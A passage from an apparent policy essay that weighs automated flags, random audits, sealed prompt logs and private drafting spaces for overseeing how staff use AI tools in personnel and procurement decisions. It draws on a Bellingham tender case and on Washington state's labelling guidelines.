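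Automated flags look excellent in the table, but hiding names from reviewers has limits. It does mean that a reviewer can't easily single out a manager they dislike, and requiring a second person to agree before a name is revealed prevents one reviewer from revealing it out of curiosity. But the text often reveals who wrote it, as when a prompt mentions "my three analysts in Derby". Staff also know that software reads everything connected with a decision, so hiding their names may not make them feel much freer.

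Random audits are the least intrusive method. The auditor starts with the decision, the complete record and the document the reader received, all of which the organisation would keep anyway. Comparing them can expose missing emails or an unexplained change of verdict. The auditor needs to see prompts only if the decision doesn't match the record. Random audits cover only a sample of decisions, but a deployer can enlarge the sample for decisions that could lead to someone losing their job.

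A sealed log is a record that the system keeps but nobody can routinely open. Thiel and colleagues describe a mild version at Symphony, a messaging platform for financial firms, where managers can monitor conversations only as far as record-keeping and legal compliance require. For a sealed log of prompts, the personnel department could hold one key and a staff representative the other, with both needed to open the sessions named in a complaint. The main problem is that many victims, like Origin SmartCity in Bellingham, don't know that anything happened, so they wouldn't file a complaint.

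Audits can find cases that nobody complains about, and reviewers can use sealed logs to explain what an audit finds. A deployer that uses both can add automated flags for a few high-stakes tasks once it has tested the detector with planted sessions. Starting with flags would intrude more on privacy before anyone knew whether the detector worked.

### Room to draft

Some people would go further and give staff a drafting space that no one else ever reads. People often find out what they think by writing. A manager who types "I want this person gone" may see from the AI tool's answer that the evidence is weak, and write a fair review the next day. If that sentence can be brought up in a disciplinary hearing, the manager will not type it and will miss the chance to hear an objection. Similarly, American freedom of information law protects some internal deliberation so that officials can argue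 frankly before they decide.

The counterargument is that people affected by an official decision are owed an account of how it was made. Bellingham's staffer was drafting too, and a private drafting space would have hidden the request to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". Washington's guidelines for state employees strongly favor disclosure. According to Sanford, they call for AI-generated content to carry a label with the model, the exact prompt and the reviewer's name. None of the city records behind the news stories had such a label, so the principle hasn't yet had much effect on practice.

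A deployer can address most of the concerns in both arguments by separating drafts from the official run. Managers could try out ideas in an unlogged space, but the rating would have to come from asking the standard question about the complete record on a logged system. A manager who spent an hour in private looking for the harshest wording would gain little, because that wording wouldn't go into the official run.

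This works less well when the draft is the product. A list of tender requirements doesn't answer a standard question, and someone could write a slanted list in private and paste it into the official form. Such documents still need a purchasing officer to question each requirement, or a rule that staff draft them in the logged system from the start.
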